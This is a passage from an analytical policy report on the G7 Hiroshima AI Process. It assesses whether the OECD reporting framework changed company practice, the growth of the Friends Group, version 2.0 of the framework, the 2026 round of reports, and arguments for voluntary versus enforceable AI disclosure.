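Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them and what the auditor found. They also explain why companies might resist. A voluntary scheme needs both good and bad performers to take part, but a firm with good practices gains little from a report that readers cannot compare with its rivals' reports, and a firm with poor practices has reason to keep comparison difficult.

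The first round's loose format let very different organisations join and gave smaller ones a way to see how larger companies organise their work. Interviewees had evidently read one another's reports, since they complained about how much the level of detail varied. The work inside companies also seems to have been useful, though the evidence comes from the people who did it. These benefits are good reasons to keep the questionnaire, but it does not provide the accountability that was part of the Trento mandate. In June 2025 CAIDP called the reports a "meaningful step" but urged the G7 to turn the HAIP's principles into enforceable law. In December the G7 ministers made the smaller request that the OECD make the published reports easier to understand.

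### Whether the Code changed what companies do

The OECD (2025) said in a press release that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but the first round of reports cannot show that these methods became more sophisticated, because there was no earlier round for comparison. None of the studies compared practices before and after October 2023, or compared the organisations that reported with similar ones that did not. Those that reported had volunteered, and may already have been more careful than the others.

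Some of the practices they described also fit the Code well but are much older than it, so the Code cannot have caused them. Google's report mentions a scheme that since November 2010 has paid outsiders for finding security flaws, and annual reports on responsible AI that go back to 2019. Anthropic lists most of the practices in its report under the heading "Voluntary Commitments", which could refer to its promises to the White House as well as to the G7 text.

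Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether filling in the questionnaire had helped change their internal policies, but they give no count of the answers. Even many positive answers would have shown only that the questionnaire affected company policies, not that companies built and released models more safely. The question that ministers raised at Trento about the Code's impact and effectiveness was still open in January 2026.

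### Traces of European law

If practices were becoming more alike, the EU's AI Act might be the cause. The OECD found that organisations' approaches to classifying risk generally fit frameworks such as its own AI Principles and the Act. This is the best evidence in the first round that European law was influencing companies, including some based outside Europe. The Act was less than a year old at the time, but companies often prepare for a law before its duties apply to them.

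The individual reports are more mixed. OpenAI lists "OECD and EU AI guidelines" fourth among the standards behind its risk management, after two sets of security standards and the American NIST framework. Google's answer to the same question names the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but no European law. Anthropic's report does not mention EU law, though some of the pages it links to may. Telephone and IT service companies stress compliance with their national regulations.

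A company's reference to the Act is weak evidence that the Act changed its practices. The company may have changed a procedure to comply, or it may cite the Act because an existing procedure already fits and the citation looks good to European customers. The OECD's summary gives no example of a practice that a company adopted because of the Act. On this evidence, the Act was one influence among several, and American guidance and international standards were at least as visible in the reports of the three leading developers. The evidence that the G7 Code influenced companies is even weaker, because the OECD based its questions on the Code's eleven actions. The answers would have covered those topics even if no company had changed anything because of the Code.

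## More countries, diverging policies and a second round of reports, 2025 and 2026

By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had declared support for the HAIP, and later that year organisations filed a second, larger round of reports. Meanwhile, policies diverged among the governments whose rules the Code was supposed to fit. The United States relied more heavily on companies' promises, while the EU began to apply its AI law to general-purpose models but postponed other parts of it.

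### Who belongs to the Friends Group

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the HAIP Friends Group on 2 May 2024, at a side event of an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam as joining by the end of that year. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025, and eight more members joined between the end of October 2025 and March 2026.

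A government that joins the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group does not have to pass a law or get its companies to report. The group's Action Plan (2026) describes it as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the HAIP".

Not all the members are democracies. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 58 members, including Viet Nam and Laos, both ruled by a single communist party. Brunei, an absolute monarchy, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, are also on the list. These governments have declared support for a process whose Code includes an instruction to developers not to build systems that undermine democratic values.

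The HAIP is still an agreement among democracies in the sense that G7 members negotiated its texts, but that description does not fit the Friends Group. The World Economic Forum (2025), one of the group's partner organisations, makes a reasonable case for broad membership, arguing that the process gives countries without AI institutions a flexible way to adopt shared principles before they regulate. But states with very different political systems could all join without changing anything at home, so the number of members is poor evidence that their rules have become more alike.

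### The Action Plan and the Partners' Community

The group has met twice in person, both times in Tokyo. At the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, 34 of the 66 members took part, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, and Japan was the only G7 country among them. Malaysia and Cambodia gave the ministerial keynotes.

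The meeting produced the Action Plan 2026, a set of projects that members and partners volunteered to run over the following year. Half of the plan covers governance, through seminars, studies of interoperability, and workshops on the OECD's principles and Reporting Framework. The other half is about putting AI to use, and includes an "AI Academy" that Japan and the World Bank are to run to train people from member countries.

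Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only countries whose governments lead projects in the plan. Britain's foreign office co-hosts a Thai workshop on the OECD's policy toolkit, but neither the US government nor any EU institution leads a project.

The Partners' Community supplies most of the remaining projects. It began in February 2025 with 16 organisations and had 38 by March 2026. Members include companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, international bodies such as the World Bank, and civil society groups such as CAIDP. Some proposed new work. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most capable systems, and Adobe proposed a seminar on Content Credentials, which attach a record of origin to a file. Other entries mostly describe existing work. Autodesk, which makes design software, mentions the 40 or more "transparency cards"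 it has published about AI features in its products, and Anthropic mentions its Transparency Hub.

The interoperability studies are the most directly relevant to whether countries' rules are compatible. Singapore and Japan are comparing the Code with an expanded version of the ASEAN guide. Fayston Preparatory School, the Korean school that reported in 2025, is comparing the Reporting Framework with school accreditation rules. Both studies could be useful to those involved, but neither covers the EU's AI Act or American policy.

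### Washington's accord with the AI companies

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and quotes its premise that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the removal of regulations first in its summary of the plan (*2025 AI Action Plan*). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers choose whether to take part.

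On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, though Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

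The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

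The accord is more demanding than the G7 Code on audits, which the Code leaves out, and it brings American voluntary policy closer to what Vestager had wanted in 2023. It requires less publicity than the Code, since companies have to announce only one of the five dated commitments, the timetable for technical controls. The accord also covers Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had filed no report with the OECD by the end of November 2026.

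### Changes in European and Japanese law

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties under the AI Act for such models, which began to apply in August 2025. Companies that do not sign have to show this some other way. The code of practice covers some of the same subjects as the G7 Code, but that alone does not show that its drafters borrowed from the Hiroshima process.

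Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, reports that the EU has deferred them to December 2027 or later.

Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. The law promotes AI research and use, and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The year before, Japan's governing party had proposed a much stricter statute for the most powerful models.

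The legal positions of the EU and the US government are therefore at least as far apart as they were in 2023. A developer of a leading model has enforceable duties in Europe but mostly voluntary commitments at the federal level in the United States. The gap is narrower if state law is included. Saeri and colleagues point out that California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, and that the EU requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The G7 Code names no authority to receive such reports, and neither requirement is evidence of the Code's influence.

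### The G7 turns to adoption

The G7 also came to support the process as a means of encouraging AI adoption. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers had asked for monitoring to find out whether the Code worked. On 17 June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders issued a statement at Kananaskis, *AI for Prosperity*, with a roadmap for getting more businesses to use AI. In the roadmap, quoted by CAIDP, they planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust".

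The ministers who met in Montréal on 9 December 2025 took a similar position, crediting the Reporting Framework with "facilitating user trust by reinforcing accountability" and noting the interest in its continued use. They issued a separate statement on a toolkit to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency and alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. Canada's texts had mainly praised the existing scheme and encouraged its use, whereas this was a redesign. It continued the emphasis on smaller firms, and the announcement, OECD (2026), gives wider participation as the aim, "with a particular focus on small and medium enterprises".

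Monitoring can support trust, since a company deserves more trust when its answers withstand scrutiny. But a government that wants to encourage adoption has less reason to welcome an embarrassing report than one that wants to know whether a code is working.

### Version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework

The main change is that organisations now answer questions according to their role, whereas under version 1 they all faced the same ones. The OECD distinguishes model developers, application developers (who build products on a model) and deployers (who use AI in their own operations). A hospital that uses someone else's model, for example, can now concentrate on questions about that use.

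The OECD also replaced open-ended questions with structured ones, which should reduce the general remarks that made the first reports hard to compare. It added questions on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and on systemic risks, with indicative thresholds. Organisations can refer to entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI instead of describing each tool again. A pilot with organisations from seven countries helped refine the form.

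Version 2.0 looks looser in one respect, because the OECD only invites the annual updates that version 1 required. The OECD still does not verify what organisations submit. Its disclaimer now also covers recognition under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. A customer who sees the brand without the disclaimer could easily mistake it for either.

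### The 35 reports of 2026

On 30 November 2026, the OECD register contained 35 reports from that year, 31 of them with a publication date of 2 October. Ten came from France, which had none in 2025.

| Where the organisation is based | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other EU countries | 4 | 3 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
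| South Korea, India and Israel | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Organisations outside France filed the same number of reports as the year before. The French presidency and the recruiting around the launch most likely explain the French increase, though the register cannot prove this. There were still no reports from Italy, the United Kingdom or any of the Friends Group countries in Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America.

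EU organisations submitted 13 reports in the second round, up from four in the first. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro; Malt, a freelance marketplace; and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. This range suits a scheme for everyone who builds or uses AI, but the European reports add little about the most advanced models, the Code's original subject, because none of the organisations is a leading developer of them. The main newcomer among developers of large language models was Cohere, from Canada.

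Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That count includes Google, which is probably the unnamed American organisation in the register, because the entry for its 2025 report also lacks a name. Nine organisations did not report again, including Amazon, SoftBank, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21. All nine had filed their previous reports more than 12 months earlier.

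Some of these absences are odd, because Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Mistral AI had pledged in May to report under version 2.0. Mistral, France's best-known model developer, had also stayed out of the first round. The OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged, and 20 of them had a 2026 report on the register by the end of November. Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando were among the other large companies that had pledged but had no report there.

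Organisations that pledged in May to report did not promise to publish by November. The OECD accepts reports at any time, and set 1 September only as the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis. Some organisations, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, reported without having been on the list. Still, barely more than a third of the named organisations have reported after six months, so the number of pledges is a poor guide to participation. Nobody penalises an organisation that fails to report, and the OECD did not say in its announcement what will happen to unfulfilled pledges.

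### Risks without measures, and measures without risks

Saeri and colleagues examined the questions in version 2.0 of the form and consider them an improvement, particularly the structured format and the separate roles. They note that some response options refer to specific risk areas and that one question invites organisations to describe uses in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

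They object that the OECD does not ask organisations which risks they face or which measures address each risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces. For example, a bank might report that it tests its AI systems before use, logs incidents and has a committee to review them. Readers would not learn whether the tests check for discrimination in lending, fraud by outsiders or leaks of customers' data, so they could not judge whether the bank is running the right tests.

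The rest of the study suggests that companies seldom connect their measures to risks unprompted. The researchers took the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900, and searched 539 of their public documents for mentions of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32 percent acknowledged none of the risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62 percent. Seventy-one of the top 100 described some measures against AI risks, but they rarely tied a measure to a specific risk. Developers of general-purpose models acknowledged more risks than other companies did. Among these developers, 85 percent mentioned discrimination but only 15 percent mentioned misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

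The researchers collected the documents behind these figures in early 2026, before version 2.0 launched, so the figures do not test that version. Their sample of listed companies also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company may manage a risk well without saying so publicly. The criticism of the questionnaire does not depend on the figures, since anyone can check it by reading the questions. The OECD could address it by adding a short table in which organisations match each main risk to a measure.

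Saeri and colleagues go further and propose that every large company report on a small common core of risks, plus others that depend on its sector and its role in developing or using AI. Version 2.0 already separates the roles, so that part would be the easiest to adopt. A common list of risks would be harder to agree on, because companies would have to publicly discuss subjects that most of them now say nothing about.

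### Enforceable law or more participants

CAIDP thought better questions would not be enough. In its June 2025 statement to the G7 leaders, it wrote that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked the G7 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also wanted bans on AI that violates human rights, and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control. CAIDP is itself a participant in the HAIP. It has joined the Partners' Community, added the process to its training syllabus and offered to run a webinar about it under the Action Plan.

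The OECD argues for bringing in more organisations because reporting adds to a shared understanding of how organisations manage AI and lets them demonstrate their approach. A scheme with demanding rules would probably lose many of the small firms that joined in 2026, which have no compliance departments to teach them the same things. But a small firm's report does nothing to hold a large developer to account. The companies whose mistakes could do the most damage can also leave the scheme without penalty, and Amazon's missing report is a mild example of this problem.

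A legal duty to report would be a middle course. Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with climate disclosure, which began as inconsistent voluntary statements, gained a common framework in 2017 and later became compulsory in some countries. They cite research finding that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers once they had to publish them. The climate example supports the OECD's work on a common form, since legislators could adopt one that companies already know. It also supports CAIDP's position, because the measured change in behaviour came with the legal requirement. The comparison is imperfect because there is no unit for the risks of an AI system equivalent to tonnes of emissions.
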